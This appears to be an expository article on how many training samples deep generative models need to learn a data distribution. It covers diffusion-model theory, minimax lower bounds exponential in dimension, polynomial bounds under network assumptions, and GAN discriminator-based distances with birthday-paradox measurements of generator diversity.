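# How many training samples a deep generative model needs to learn a data distribution: theory, measurements on images, and the gap between them

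## What it means to learn a distribution from samples

A generative model learns from a set of examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new examples of the same kind. From this finite set, it has to learn the underlying distribution, meaning which images can occur and how probable each kind is. Statisticians have long studied how many examples this takes, and the classical answer is discouragingly large.

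The statistics notes *The curse of dimensionality* tabulate how many samples a standard smoothing method needs as the number of dimensions grows. To match the accuracy guarantee that 100 samples give in one dimension, the method needs 631 samples in three dimensions and 63,096 in eight. An image of 80 by 80 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel, has 6,400 dimensions, for which the same formula gives a number of samples more than 2,500 digits long. Yet *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 100,000 face images of that size were enough for two networks with no training images in common to generate nearly the same new faces.

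These two numbers don't contradict each other as they stand, because the first comes from a guarantee that covers every sufficiently smooth density, and the second is an observation about faces and one kind of network. It also isn't obvious that two networks that agree have both learned the right distribution. To compare the numbers, we need to define some terms, starting with what the model learns from and what it produces.

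### Distributions and the models that learn them

For photographs of faces, the data distribution p has no known formula, and researchers have only n training samples. The theory treats these samples as independent draws from p, meaning that every image comes from the same distribution and no image carries information about another. Real datasets violate this assumption slightly because they contain near-duplicates, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues deleted images whose similarity to another exceeded 0.95.

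A generative model defines a second distribution, q, from which a computer can draw samples. Learning means bringing q close to p, and there are several ways to build q:

- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones.
- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) compress each example into a short random code and learn to rebuild the example from it. Decoding a fresh random code gives a new sample.
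- Autoregressive models produce one pixel or word at a time, each conditioned on the ones before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole.
- Flows push noise through an invertible map, so that the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of every output.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, and generate by removing it from pure noise.

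Most of the current theory concerns diffusion models, so their workings need more than a sentence.

### How a diffusion model works

Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of a clean image x gives a noisy image y. The values of σ range from barely visible noise to noise strong enough to hide the image. At each σ, the noisy images have a density p_σ, which is p blurred by a Gaussian. The blur is useful in itself because p may have no density at all. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, gives the example of a distribution on a circle in the plane, where the density is effectively infinite because the circle has zero area. With any amount of noise, the blurred distribution has a finite density.

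Next, train a network f, the denoiser, to recover the clean image. The training objective is the squared error

E‖x − f(y, σ)‖²,

averaged over images, noise draws and noise levels. Ideally the average over images would run over p. In practice it runs over the n training images, because those are all anyone has. The best possible denoiser under p is the conditional mean, f*(y, σ) = E[x | y]: the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y. For a very noisy y this is a blurry, generic face.

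The denoiser matters because it contains the score, the gradient of log p_σ, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. The link is Tweedie's formula, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace to work by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961:

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ².

The proof starts from the density p_σ(y), which is the integral over clean images x of p(x) times a Gaussian centred at x. Differentiating that Gaussian with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². The score is the derivative of log p_σ(y), so we also divide by p_σ(y). This turns the integral into the average of (x − y)/σ² over the clean images compatible with y, which is the right-hand side. As a check in one dimension, if x is standard normal and σ = 1, then y has variance 2 and its score is −y/2. The formula gives the same result, because the best guess at x is y/2 and y/2 − y = −y/2.

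Generation runs the noising backwards. Start from pure noise at a large σ. To lower the noise variance by a small amount η, replace y with

y + η × (score at y) + √η × (fresh Gaussian noise),

and repeat until almost no noise remains. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, put the usual number of steps in the hundreds. They describe a variant that also shrinks the image as it adds noise, so that the process ends in a standard Gaussian, but the logic is the same. They also explain why samplers stop at a small positive σ: if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, the score grows without limit as σ goes to zero.

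One can also sample deterministically by taking half the score step and adding no fresh noise. In the limit of small steps, this sampler is a flow with a computable density.

### From denoising error to an error in the distribution

The training objective is about denoising, and nothing so far shows that a good denoiser gives a good q. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, supplied the missing link. They measure the gap between p and q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p log(p/q), which is the average over real data of the log of the true density divided by the model's. For the noising process above, their theorem becomes

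KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ∫₀^∞ E‖true score − learned score‖² σ dσ.

The score error, summed over all noise levels, is an upper bound on the error in the learned distribution. (The original statement stops at a finite noise level and includes an extra term for the mismatch between fully noised data and the noise from which the sampler starts.) The proof compares the trajectories of two random processes, the true noising process run in reverse and the sampler. The final image is the endpoint of a trajectory, and discarding the rest of the trajectory can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the image distributions is at most the divergence between the trajectory distributions. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on random processes, then expresses the trajectory divergence in terms of the squared difference between the true and learned scores.

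Substituting Tweedie's formula gives the version that Kadkhodaie and colleagues use, where MSE is the mean squared denoising error:

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ∫₀^∞ [MSE(f, σ) − MSE(f*, σ)] / σ³ dσ.

A network that denoised as well as possible at every noise level would therefore have learned p exactly. This makes learning a distribution a regression problem, so we can ask how many samples it takes to estimate a score.

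The right-hand side of the inequality averages over p, not over the training set, so a small training loss alone does not guarantee a small bound. The bound also cannot be computed for photographs, because f* is unknown. It covers only the sampler that adds fresh noise, in the limit of infinitely small steps. For the deterministic sampler, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that a small score error is not enough, and obtains a bound by also controlling higher derivatives. Chen and colleagues survey results for finite steps, which add a discretisation error to the score error.

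### Four distances

Whether q has moved closer to p depends on which distance is used. Song and colleagues also trained networks with the weighting their theorem recommends. Likelihood, which KL divergence measures, improved consistently across datasets, but FID, the standard image-quality score, got slightly worse.

**Total variation (TV)** is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one event. It equals ½∫|p − q| and runs from 0 to 1. If a tenth of real faces wear glasses and the model never draws glasses, TV is at least 0.1. TV ignores how far apart the outcomes are. The TV between a distribution concentrated at 0 and one concentrated at 0.001 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the second were concentrated at 1,000. Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues (2017) give a less artificial example in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian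 Mixtures*, where two Gaussians have a TV of 1 even though their covariance matrices nearly agree in every entry.

**KL divergence** punishes omissions far more severely. The model without glasses has infinite KL divergence, because it gives zero density to images that occur. This makes KL guarantees very hard to get. Ashtiani and colleagues consider a mixture of two bell curves on a line, one of them with weight far below 1/n. A sample of size n will probably contain nothing from the rare curve and so no clue to where it sits. They conclude that no fixed number of samples can guarantee any finite KL divergence, even for this simple class. (The score-error integral is at least as large as the KL divergence, so no fixed number can guarantee that either.)

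KL penalizes junk samples only lightly, however. A model that produces junk half the time and perfect samples otherwise scores at most log 2, or one bit per image, worse than a perfect model. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, that is 0.0003 bits per dimension, too little to show in the 2.83 bits per dimension that Song and colleagues report for their best model.

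**Wasserstein-1 distance** is the least average distance one must move probability to turn q into p. It depends on how far apart outcomes are, so the point masses at 0 and 0.001 are 0.001 apart. It is not very sensitive to fine detail, because a light grain that any viewer would notice moves each image only a short distance.

**Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** compares images through Inception, a network built to classify photographs. One runs real and generated images through it, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of its internal features for each set, and computes

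‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID is better. A model that generates only young faces gets a high FID because the mean and spread of the image features both shift. FID misses any difference that changes neither the mean nor the spread.

A model that stores the training set and returns a random image from it scores very differently depending on the metric. If p has a density, the model's TV distance is 1, because the stored images have probability one under q and zero under p, and its KL divergence is infinite. Its Wasserstein-1 distance shrinks as n grows, though perhaps very slowly. With a large training set, its FID is close to zero, the best possible score.

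### Sample complexity, and an easy case

The sample complexity of a method is defined for a class of distributions, an error ε and a failure probability δ. It is the smallest n such that, for every p in the class, the method takes n independent samples from p and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a distribution q within distance ε of p. The hardest distribution in the class to learn therefore determines n. Statisticians often fix n instead and look for the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. The minimax rate is how fast that error falls as n grows.

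Gaussians are relatively easy to learn. Suppose p is a Gaussian in d dimensions with identity covariance and an unknown mean. The obvious way to estimate the mean is to average the n samples. Each coordinate of the average has variance 1/n, so the estimate lies about √(d/n) from the true mean. The TV between two such Gaussians is at most half the distance between their means, so the error falls below ε once n exceeds roughly d/(4ε²). If the covariance is also unknown, there are about d²/2 more numbers to estimate, and the required number of samples rises to order d²/ε².

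*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states the full results, which it calls folklore. Up to constant factors, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient when the covariance is known, and (d² + log(1/δ))/ε² when it is unknown. Ashtiani and colleagues proved the lower bound for unknown covariance, up to logarithmic factors. They construct a family of Gaussians whose size is exponential in d² by slightly stretching the identity covariance along random subspaces. Any two members are far enough apart in TV that a successful method must tell them apart, but so close in KL divergence that each sample gives very little information about which one produced it. A mixture of m Gaussians requires only about md²/ε² samples.

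The number of samples required is therefore polynomial in d, far smaller than a number with 2,500 digits but still large. For 80-by-80 images and a TV error of 0.1, d²/ε² is about 4 billion. Ignoring constants, 100,000 images would not be enough to learn an arbitrary Gaussian at that resolution, let alone the distribution of faces. If the face networks did learn something close to p, either the relevant distance is weaker than TV, or faces have structure that a general covariance matrix lacks and the networks use it.

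Learning a Gaussian is tractable because the method assumes that the distribution is Gaussian. A histogram, which divides space into boxes and counts the points in each, doesn't make that assumption, and Ashtiani and colleagues point out that it needs exponentially many samples in d to learn the same Gaussian. Ten slices along each axis make 10^d boxes, nearly all of them empty. We can't assume that photographs are Gaussian, and if we assume only that their density is smooth, every method needs exponentially many samples.

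## Why the worst case needs exponentially many samples

In high dimensions, a smooth density can still vary independently in an enormous number of small regions, and a sample carries information only about the region it lands in. Statisticians have used this to prove a lower bound on the error of any method, whatever its architecture, training procedure or computing budget.

### The lower bound

We start with the uniform distribution on the cube of all possible images, which has one axis per pixel, and divide the cube into M cells of width h. In each cell, we smoothly shift a little probability from one part to another, tossing a coin to choose the direction. This gives 2^M possible densities, all of them smooth. To learn the density, a method has to determine the direction of the shift in every cell, and only the samples inside a cell help determine its direction.

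If the density is smooth, meaning its slope can't exceed some constant, a ripple of width h can rise only about h above the base. Detecting a relative change of h takes about 1/h² samples, for the same reason that it takes thousands of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one. With h = 0.1, each cell needs about 100 samples. In one dimension there are 10 cells, so about 1,000 samples are enough, but three dimensions need 100,000 and ten dimensions need 10^12. With far fewer samples, any method gets a fixed fraction of the cells wrong, which leaves a TV error of about h.

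*Approximation Families and the Statistical Efficiency of Denoising Score Matching* (Miyatake, 2026) gives the full argument for a cube whose opposite faces are joined, so it has no boundary. The densities in the class lie between two positive constants, and their derivatives of order s − 1 can't change faster than a fixed rate. For s = 1, this limits the slope of the density.

The ripple in cell j is a fixed smooth function φ, with total integral zero, shrunk to fit the cell:

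φ_j(x) = h^s φ((x − x_j)/h).

Shrinking a function's width by a factor h multiplies each derivative by 1/h. The factor h^s in front exactly cancels this for the derivative of order s, so h^s is the greatest height that smoothness s permits. The family of densities is then

p_θ = 1 + a Σ θ_j φ_j, with every θ_j equal to +1 or −1,

where the sum runs over about h^(-d) cells and the small constant a keeps the density positive.

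Now flip a single sign. The TV between the old density and the new one is about the height of the ripple times the volume of the cell, which is h^(s+d). The KL divergence between them is about the squared height times the volume, h^(2s+d). KL divergence adds up over independent samples, so a dataset of n samples has a divergence of about n·h^(2s+d). Choose h to be a small multiple of n^(-1/(2s+d)), and this total becomes a small constant. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then shows that the two versions of the density produce datasets whose distributions overlap heavily, so no test can reliably recover the sign. Assouad's lemma, a standard tool, adds up the damage over all the cells. The expected TV error of any method, on the hardest member of the family, is at least a constant times

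h^(-d) × h^(s+d) = h^s, which is of order n^(-s/(2s+d)).

Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, get the same exponent by counting distinguishable densities. At resolution ε, a class of smoothness s contains about exp(ε^(-d/s)) of them, up to a constant in the exponent, but n samples are enough to distinguish only about exp(nε²). The two counts match when ε = n^(-s/(2s+d)).

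The densities used to prove the bound are almost uniform, so a typical sample from any of them looks like grey static rather than a photograph. The model has to learn each density's slight deviations from uniformity. The bound applies to photographs only if all we know about their distribution is that it belongs to the class the bound covers.

### The number for a small image

Solving ε = n^(-s/(2s+d)) for n gives

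n = ε^(-(2 + d/s)).

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 1,024. With s = 1 and a TV error of 0.1, the exponent is 1,026, so the formula gives 10^1026 samples, or 100 samples in each of 10^1024 cells. The same rate with s = 2 gives the previous section's figures of 631 samples for three dimensions and 63,096 for eight.

At realistic sample sizes, adding data barely reduces the worst-case error. With d = 1,024 and s = 1, going from one image to 100,000 lowers the error by about 1.1%. Another tenfold increase lowers it by a further 0.2%, and halving the error would take about 10^309 times as much data.

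Extra smoothness greatly reduces the number of samples needed, because the exponent depends on the ratio d/s. At s = 10 the formula gives about 10^104 samples, and at s = 100 about 2 × 10^12. But s = 100 requires a density in 1,024 dimensions to have a hundred well-behaved derivatives, which is a strong assumption that nobody has a way to check for photographs.

All these figures ignore constants, which depend on d. In 1,024 dimensions, a random point in a cell is on average only about 1/2,000 of the cell's width from the nearest wall, where the ripple must be zero. If the slope has a fixed limit, the ripples are therefore much smaller than h at most points, and the construction yields a smaller error than the formula suggests. In *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, McDonald (2017) tracked the dependence on d for a different family of error measures, which includes the root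 of the integrated squared error. The resulting lower bound is of order (d^d/n^s)^(1/(2s+d)), which is larger than the usual rate, but it applies only once n passes a threshold that is itself exponential in d². McDonald also finds that d must grow at least slightly more slowly than log n for estimation to remain possible as dimensions are added. The figure of 10^1026 is therefore a fair indication of the exponent but not a literal count of the images needed.

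### Returning the training set

A model that returns random training images gets closer to p in Wasserstein-1 distance as n grows, but very slowly. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that for a d-dimensional distribution, this distance shrinks at a rate of exactly n^(-1/d).

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a short proof that the rate can't be faster. The proof places a ball of radius r around each of the n training images. The volume of a ball is proportional to r^d, so if r is a small enough multiple of n^(-1/d), the balls together contain less than half of the probability. More than half of the probability is then outside the balls and has to move at least r to reach a training image, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least r/2. The proof doesn't depend on how the n images were chosen, so it covers any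 model that can output only n different images.

For uniform static, the volumes are known, so the bound can be calculated with its constant included. Suppose each of 1,024 pixels ranges from −1 to 1 and the allowed average movement is 3.2, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.1. A model that only returns stored images would then need more than 10^394 of them.

Smoothness doesn't help such a model. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) derives the same n^(-1/d) as an upper bound when the density lies between two positive constants, and the argument with the balls applies to every distribution that has a density, smooth or not. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts the Wasserstein rate with the law of large numbers, in which the squared error of an average falls as 1/n in any dimension. A hundred thousand faces are enough to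 estimate the average face well, but without further assumptions they give almost no information about how faces are distributed around it.

This matters for diffusion models because the exact minimiser of their training loss reproduces the training set. Oko and colleagues point out that an earlier guarantee by De Bortoli assumed a network that fits this minimiser almost perfectly. That guarantee therefore has the same n^(-1/d) rate, which no smoothness assumption could have improved.

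### Diffusion models come close to the limit

A method that beats the training set has to use the smoothness of p. Oko and colleagues proved that diffusion models can, and that they come within powers of log n of the best possible TV rate. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The data fill the cube [−1, 1]^d, and the density there lies between 1/C and C for some constant C.
- The density has smoothness s in the Besov sense, a broad definition that covers the usual classes of differentiable functions and even admits some discontinuous ones.
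- Near the faces of the cube, the density is infinitely smooth. Just outside the cube the noised density becomes tiny, which makes the score hard to approximate there.
- The network is fully connected, with a limited number of nonzero weights, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss among all such networks.

The condition on the density is strange for images, because it implies that the probability densities of a patch of static and a face differ by at most a factor of C². Under these assumptions, the expected TV error is at most of order n^(-s/(2s+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

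The rate comes from choosing the right size of network. Suppose the network has N nonzero weights. With N pieces to work with, it can divide the cube into N cells of width N^(-1/d). Inside a cell, a polynomial can match a function of smoothness s to within about the width to the power s. The squared approximation error is therefore about

N^(-2s/d).

The pieces Oko and colleagues use are splines blurred by the same Gaussian noise as the data. A blurred spline still works well as a building block at low noise levels, and a very small network can compute each one. At higher noise levels, the blur makes the score smoother and therefore easier to approximate.

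More weights reduce this error but are harder to pin down from n samples. Each weight adds about 1/n to the squared error, just as each unknown coordinate did when the task was to estimate the mean of a Gaussian. The squared estimation error is thus about

N/n.

Setting N^(-2s/d) equal to N/n gives N^((2s+d)/d) = n, so the best size is

N = n^(d/(2s+d)).

The squared score error is then N/n = n^(-2s/(2s+d)). Song and colleagues' inequality uses this error to bound the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality then bounds TV by a constant times the square root of KL, which gives a rate of n^(-s/(2s+d)). The sampler's starting and stopping points add two more errors, but these are negligible for a suitable noise range.

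The best N also equals h^(-d) for the h in the lower bound, where the data can barely resolve the ripple in each cell. The network therefore has roughly one weight per cell. For 100,000 images with d = 1,024 and s = 1, that is about 98,000 weights, or roughly one per image.

In Wasserstein-1 distance, the best possible error is smaller by one more factor of h, because correcting the mistaken ripples means moving a fraction h^s of the probability across cells of width h, giving an error of about h^(s+1), or n^(-(s+1)/(2s+d)). Oko and colleagues nearly match this rate too, but only after changing the training procedure to split the noise range into about log n bands and train a separate network on each. At noise level σ, the density has no detail finer than σ, so a smaller network is enough when σ is large. At low noise the score is hard to learn, but the sampler moves the image only about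 σ from there on, so mistakes have little effect. Their exponent is (s + 1 − δ)/(2s + d), where δ can be any fixed positive number. *Generalization bounds for score-based generative models* (2025) later removed δ, leaving a gap of only logarithmic factors.

Here are the rates side by side for the 32-by-32 image, with constants and logarithms ignored:

| Method and distance | Error falls as | Samples for error 0.1 (d = 1,024, s = 1) |
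|---|---|---|
| Best method, TV | n^(-s/(2s+d)) | 10^1026 |
| Best method, Wasserstein-1 | n^(-(s+1)/(2s+d)) | 10^513 |
| Returning training images, Wasserstein-1 | n^(-1/d) | 10^1024 |

Using the smoothness halves the number of digits in the last comparison. It's a vast improvement that leaves the task just as impossible.

### Results since 2023

Several groups have since weakened the assumptions. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues removed the lower bound on the density in 2024, and Cai and Li obtained minimax rates for the deterministic sampler in 2025. In the survey's account, the statistical difficulty lies in estimating the score, because sampling adds little error once the score estimate converges at the right rate.

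Estimating the score also takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension d in the worst case. Wibisono and colleagues proved a minimax rate of n^(-2/(d+4)) for the squared error with n samples, for distributions with light tails and a score of bounded slope, as cited in *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, 2026). With d = 1,024, a squared error of 0.01 would take about 10^1028 samples.

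Miyatake proves an upper bound for an explicit estimator that represents the score with sine waves instead of a network, keeps all frequencies up to a cutoff, and computes their coefficients directly from the data. Balancing approximation and estimation error as before gives a KL error of n^(-2s/(2s+d)), which matches the lower bound without any logarithmic factors. A finite KL guarantee is possible here, unlike for the mixture with a very rare component, because these densities never fall below a positive constant. Replacing the sine waves with polynomials can make the variance grow exponentially with the polynomial's degree, even in one dimension, which Miyatake proves for the version of the noising process that also shrinks the image.

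Samplers stop at a positive noise level, so a model may only need to learn a slightly blurred version of p. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a lower bound on any estimator's KL error at a fixed noise level. The bound changes form when nσ^d reaches 1, which is about one sample per cell of width σ. With σ = 0.1 and d = 1,024, this happens at 10^1024 samples.

Discrete data, such as text, have no smoothness to exploit, and the difficulty of learning them depends on the number of possible outcomes. *Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Under Sparsity* (2026) uses a lower bound by Mourtada for distributions in which only l states have positive probability. With n samples, the KL error is at least of order l/n, times a logarithm of the total number of states. A diffusion model that generates by filling in masked symbols attains the optimal rate, but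 it still needs more samples than there are states in use. For sentences or images, the number of states in use is normally exponential in the length.

None of these results removes d from the exponent for general smooth densities, but stronger assumptions can. Oko and colleagues also prove a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension k for data on a flat subspace, and *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) proves a similar result for densities that factor into low-dimensional pieces.

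### A bound that is polynomial in the dimension

Gupta, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training*, seem at first to contradict all of this. For a network with P weights, each at most Θ in size, arranged in D layers, they show that

n ≈ d² P D · log Θ · log³(1/γ) / ε³

samples are enough, up to further logarithms. With 99% probability, the trained model generates from a distribution within TV ε of another distribution, which in turn lies close to p. The parameter γ sets that second gap, relative to the typical size of the data, in 2-Wasserstein distance (like Wasserstein-1, but based on squared distances). Nothing in the formula is exponential in d.

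The proof works by eliminating bad candidate networks. If a candidate's score is far from the true one, then with enough samples its training loss will almost certainly exceed that of the true score, so training will not select it. To eliminate all the bad candidates at once, the number of samples must grow with the logarithm of the number of essentially different networks, and this logarithm is roughly PD log Θ. In the same setting, an earlier bound by Block and colleagues grew as (Θ²P)^D, which is exponential in the depth D.

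Part of the improvement comes from a looser measure of the score error. Gupta and colleagues consider a bell curve at 0 plus a second one with weight 0.001 at either 10,000 or −10,000. A few hundred samples will probably include none from the second curve, and a network that then places it on the wrong side has a mean squared score error of around 100,000. The generated distribution changes little by comparison, because only a thousandth of the probability is in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues therefore require the score to be accurate at all but a small fraction of points, and prove that this is enough for sampling.

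The theorem by Gupta and colleagues doesn't remove the exponential for general distributions, because it assumes that some network with P weights represents the score well at every noise level used. For a general density of smoothness s, the approximation error with N weights is N^(-2s/d), which falls to ε² only when N reaches ε^(-d/s). For the 32-by-32 image with s = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means 10^1024 weights, and substituting this for P gives a bound of at least 10^1033 samples. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they avoid the exponential by assuming a network can represent the score, and they cite a bound of (d/ε)^O(d) for general distributions with light tails.

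The assumption is much more reasonable for photographs than for rippled static, since trained networks do denoise photographs well. It also replaces the question of how smooth the density is with a more useful one, how large a network its score requires. *Finite Sample Bounds for Learning with Score Matching* (Smedira, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives another polynomial bound. It assumes that the log density is a polynomial, so a limited list of coefficients describes the whole distribution, and the task is to find out which variables interact.

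The formula of Gupta and colleagues is still very pessimistic as a prediction for real networks. For ten million weights in 20 layers, with d = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 2 × 10^17 images before logarithmic factors are included, more than a trillion times the 100,000 faces.

### Networks that can fit the training set

The upper bounds describe the network with the lowest training loss in a class too small to store the data, a weakness that better constants wouldn't fix. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) argue that such results are unlikely to explain why diffusion models work in practice, partly because standard networks can memorise their training sets.

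In a representative run, Marion and Wu trained a network with 92 million parameters on 2,048 small colour photographs, which is about 45,000 parameters per image. Balancing N^(-2s/d) against N/n gives about one parameter per image, though this comparison is rough because the theorem of Oko and colleagues allows N log⁸ N nonzero weights, and the logarithms are not small. If a network of that size fully minimised its loss, it would return training images, and its Wasserstein error would fall only as n^(-1/d). The theorem of Gupta and colleagues doesn't apply either, since it requires n to be far larger than P. Its bound also gets worse as the network grows, whereas Marion and Wu found that larger networks reached better peak fidelity.

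Real training doesn't find the exact minimum, and the theorems don't account for this or for early stopping, which Marion and Wu credit for most of the novelty in large models. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* lists some guarantees for gradient descent itself, but for much simpler distributions, such as a mixture of two round Gaussians.

I would be wrong to dismiss the upper bounds on these grounds, however.

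They prove that diffusion models, which learn to denoise and then sample, can use data as efficiently as any other method of estimating a density. In three or more dimensions, their Wasserstein rate is also faster than n^(-1/d), so a model that attains it must do more than return its training set, as Marion and Wu accept.

Gao and colleagues give further evidence that good estimation doesn't depend on copying training examples. Their estimator is differentially private, so replacing any one training example barely changes the distribution of its output. When the score has bounded slope, the estimator's squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of n^(-2/(d+4)) and (nα)^(-2/(d+2)), where a smaller α means stricter privacy. For any fixed α the second term shrinks faster, so with enough data the error falls at the same rate as that of the best non-private estimator.

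The lower bound doesn't depend on the training method. It applies to both a histogram and a 92-million-parameter network trained with early stopping. Neither could recover the densities' ripples from 100,000 samples in 1,024 dimensions.

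## Weaker distances need fewer samples: the case of adversarial networks

The worst-case bound matters more for some distances than for others. GANs use a distance even weaker than Wasserstein-1, because their training compares real and generated images only through the discriminator, the network that tries to tell them apart. A discriminator of limited size can miss many differences between the two. Most of the work on this question dates from 2017 to 2022, when GANs led image generation or had just lost that lead to diffusion models.

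### What a discriminator can measure

Take a class F of functions D that assign every image a number between 0 and 1. The distance that F induces is the largest difference any of these functions shows between its average on real images and its average on generated ones:

d_F(p, q) = max over D in F of |E_p[D(x)] − E_q[D(x)]|.

If F contains every such function, this is TV, because the best D is 1 on the event whose probability differs most between p and q, and 0 elsewhere. If F contains every function with slope at most 1, this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) let F be the networks of one architecture with P parameters and called the result the neural net distance.

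They also showed why a GAN shouldn't minimise the true Wasserstein distance to its training set. Their example uses two datasets of n samples each, drawn from a Gaussian in d dimensions that is scaled so that samples lie about 1 from the centre and about √2 from each other. Unless n is exponential in d, no point in one dataset is close to any point in the other, and the Wasserstein distance between the datasets is at least 1.1. Samples from a perfect generator would therefore be at least 1.1 from the training set, while a generator that returned the training set would have a distance close to zero.

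### The covering argument

The neural net distance doesn't have this problem. Arora and colleagues proved that its value on samples is within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − e^(−P), once each distribution supplies

n ≥ c · P · log(LP/ε) / ε²

samples. Here c is a constant and L limits how fast a discriminator's output can change as its parameters change. The dimension d enters only through P and L.

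The proof starts with a single discriminator, chosen before the images are sampled. Its outputs on n images are independent numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that their average differs from the true average by more than ε/4 falls exponentially in nε², whatever the dimension of the images.

The discriminator depends on the training data, though, so the guarantee has to hold for all discriminators at once. There are infinitely many, but two with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs. A finite grid of about e^(P log(LP/ε)) parameter settings is therefore enough for every discriminator to have a neighbour on the grid whose output differs from its own by at most ε/8. The probability of a failure anywhere on the grid is at most the number of grid points times the failure probability of each, and this product is tiny once nε² is a large enough multiple of P log(LP/ε). A discriminator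 between grid points adds an error of up to ε/8 to the true average and another ε/8 to the sample average, which brings the total to at most ε/2. The generated images contribute up to another ε/2.

The number of samples needed is thus proportional to the logarithm of the number of discriminators. It doesn't depend on the size of the generator, as *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) also notes.

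The same inequality implies that a very poor generator can look perfect. Suppose a generator outputs only n fresh images drawn from p, with n as above. Every discriminator with P parameters has nearly the same average output on these images as on p, so the neural net distance is at most ε, even though the TV distance is 1. More training data would not reveal the problem, because the discriminator has too few parameters to distinguish the n images from p. Searching for copies of training images would not reveal it either, since the n images need not be in the training set.

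For a discriminator with ten million parameters and ε = 0.1, P/ε² is a billion images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee would not cover a GAN trained on 100,000 faces. Few people would find a generator with a billion different outputs repetitive. The count may be too high, though, since *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) points out that bounds based on the number of parameters can be quite loose.

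*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* shows that a neural net distance of exactly zero implies that p and q are equal, provided that weighted sums of discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. In practice, training only makes the distance small, and small differences on individual discriminators can add up to a large difference on a weighted sum of them.

### Counting a generator's outputs

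The theorem permits low diversity but doesn't show that real training produces it. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for it using the birthday paradox. A group of 23 people has about an even chance of including a shared birthday because it contains 253 pairs. If a generator produces N images equally often, any two outputs match with probability 1/N. A batch of m outputs contains about m²/2 pairs, so duplicates become likely when m reaches roughly √N. If batches of m images often contain duplicates, the support (the set of images the generator can produce) therefore contains on the order of m² images.

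Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A computer picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any of them show the same image. Arora and Zhang tried this on generators of celebrity faces and of the object photographs in CIFAR-10:

| Generator and images | Batch with duplicates at least half the time | Implied support |
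|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars and frogs | 50 each | 2,500 each |
| Stacked GAN, cats and trucks | 100 each | 10,000 each |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships | 500 each | 250,000 each |

DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, produced fewer distinct faces than the 200,000 or so in its dataset. ALI, which also learns to map images back to the noise behind them, produced more than DCGAN. For cars and frogs, the number of distinct images was smaller than the 6,000 photographs CIFAR-10 has of each. The duplicated images did not closely resemble anything in the training data, so the generators were producing new images but too few different ones, which is the failure the theorem permits.

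Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The implied support grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the theory.

The test estimates how many equally likely images would give as many duplicates, which can be fewer than the number of images the generator can produce. If one image has a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 will probably contain it twice, even if the generator can produce billions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a failure.

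The test also depends on sharp images and human judgement. With VAEs, the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same. With bedrooms, the most similar pairs shared a noise pattern that spoiled about 5% of the outputs, and the result was inconclusive. If the computer misses a duplicate, the estimate comes out too high. A large support also doesn't show that the images are realistic, since a generator could produce endlessly varied images that look nothing like the training data.

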